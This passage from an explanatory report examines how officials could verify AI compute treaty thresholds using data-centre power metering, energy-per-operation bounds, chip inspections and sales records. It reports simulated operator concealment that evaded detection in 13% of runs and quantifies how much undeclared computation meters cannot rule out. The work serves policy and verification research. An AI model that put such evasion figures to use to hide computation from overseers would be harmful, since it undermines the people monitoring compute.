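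The most serious weakness is the lack of data from real facilities, whose owners keep such measurements private. Kimpson and colleagues simulated training with Ko and Zhu's model, whose parameters are based on published measurements. They wrote the inference model themselves and have not compared it with a real site. Measurements of a single chip can't replace those of a data centre, because a single chip has no others to wait for. On one A100, the rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4%. The 96% figure justifies a trial at a working data centre, but a treaty shouldn't rely on it yet.

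Real sites could also differ from the simulation for innocent reasons. Some operators, such as Meta, smooth out power swings, so the official might need a meter closer to the chips. The detector also looks only for training that keeps all the chips in sync, which is the usual method today.

False alarms are a practical problem too. If each five-minute period has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest site would trigger about three a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from a whole day into a single decision. This rule wrongly flagged three of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

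Some false alarms would recur at the same site. Servers that process requests in large batches may have a power draw that rises and falls at a rate similar to training, and the A100's power controller also produced such a pattern. The official could infer from an alarm only that something at the site is repeating at about the speed expected of training. She would then need to ask for job records or send an inspector to find out whether it is training.

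Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who tried to hide their training. The most successful approach evaded the day-long test in 13% of simulated runs. In small training experiments, it needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. The model in those experiments had only 30 million parameters, so the extra computation needed for a frontier model could be quite different.

### Estimating how much computation ran

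A training rhythm doesn't reveal how many operations a site performed, but a threshold in operations requires that number. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, investigated whether energy use could provide it. Their starting point is a simple equation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A power meter measures only a data centre's total draw, which combines the power used for computation with overhead such as leakage, cooling and the power chips draw while idle. If each operation uses half as much energy as an official assumes, the same reading allows for twice as many operations.

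On an A100, the same type of matrix multiplication used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation, so a card drawing 200 W could be performing roughly 250 trillion operations a second or 10 trillion. The number format accounted for most of the difference, changing the energy by a factor of 13.5. The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of nearly two, and Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the voltage could change it by a further factor of 1.5.

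Suppose the official can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. The range narrows to between 1.1 and 2.19 picojoules, but it still leaves room for undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the largest amount that the meter can't rule out, as a multiple of what the chip could do at full speed in the same period at 16 bits. If the declared work uses a share h of the chip's capacity, their measurements give approximately:

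undeclared work = the smaller of 2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

The first quantity comes from energy. More declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy it should have used, so more undeclared work could go unnoticed. The second comes from capacity, since undeclared work must fit into the time declared work leaves free. The 2 is there because an A100 performs 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit speed.

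The two quantities are equal when h is about 0.42, which gives the worst case of 1.16. At that value, the chip could have done slightly more undeclared work than it could do at full speed in 16 bits for the whole period, and the meter readings couldn't rule this out. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because it assumes the least favourable value of every unknown at once. In a test on a real card, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 on the same scale, so the true limit for an A100 lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

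The official can lower the limit by rerunning the declared work on her own hardware and measuring the energy it needs. The table shows how the limit falls as she learns more, with each row including the knowledge from the rows above it. The last column applies the same ratios to 30 days at the 100 MW site, using the 16-bit peak of its GB300s. That column is only illustrative, because the measurements come from single A100s and Kimpson and colleagues have not extended the calculation to a whole facility.

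| What the official knows besides the power reading | Undeclared work she can't rule out | Operations at the 100 MW site in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| The energy the declared work needs, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 0.34 | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| That any hidden work resembles the language-model code in the tests | 0.071 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
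| That the chip was in use throughout | 0.059 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

If these ratios held at the site, power readings alone could not rule out a training run more than twice the size of California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Rerunning the declared work would rule out a run of that size within the month, but not every run above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Even with every restriction in the table, the remaining uncertainty is slightly larger than the EU's threshold.

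The improvement from rerunning the work depends on knowing the clock speed of the operator's chips, because the voltage usually changes with it. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1 and rerunning gains very little. Kimpson and colleagues say that no independent way to observe the clock is ready for use, although an antenna beside the rack might eventually work. They also had to assume how closely the official's hardware would match the operator's. Three other A100s agreed with the first to within 2–3%, but different models could vary more. With a larger mismatch, the limit would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

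The last two rows depend on assumptions about what an operator would want to hide and how the chips spent their time, so they are much less reliable than the first. All four rows also assume that the declared work really took place, which can't be proved with a power meter.

### Combining inspection, chip records and metering

An inspector who counts a site's chips can calculate the most computation it could do by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the time available. This doesn't require trusting the operator's word about utilisation. For example, the 3,200 GB300s at the 10 MW site would need about 73 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, even at their theoretical peak speed. If a site is too small to reach the threshold in any realistic time, the inspector can leave it alone unless its chips might be working with chips elsewhere.

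An official can use chip sales records to check whether an inspector has seen all of a company's chips. Suppose the records show that the company bought 40,000 GB300s, and the inspector counts 31,800 at its 100 MW site. The other 8,200 could be in storage, on their way to the site or already resold. If they are running, they need about 26 MW. Satellite images would probably reveal them if they were all in one building, but could easily miss them if they were spread across ten, so the official should ask the company where they are before searching. This check doesn't cover chips whose sale wasn't recorded.

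A power meter can monitor a data centre between inspections. If the operator has declared only inference but the meter records a power pattern typical of training, or if total energy use is higher than the declared work can explain, officials have reason to demand job records and rerun some of the work. Power readings don't identify the customer who rented the chips, so officials would also need the operator's contracts.

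For a known site above 10 MW, these methods together can establish how many chips are there, set an upper limit on what they can compute and give a good chance of noticing ordinary training. They can't yet show that a busy site stayed below a threshold number of operations. Finding small undeclared sites depends mostly on chip records and informants, because neither satellites nor utility data can reliably identify them.

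An agreement that requires chips to be switched off is easier to check. Koopmanschap and Barten describe such a requirement as the fallback when monitoring leaves too much doubt. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, even an idle A100 drew about 63 W before it had loaded any software. If the meter covers every supply to the building, a reading of zero therefore rules out any computation, so number formats, clock speeds and the type of work don't matter.
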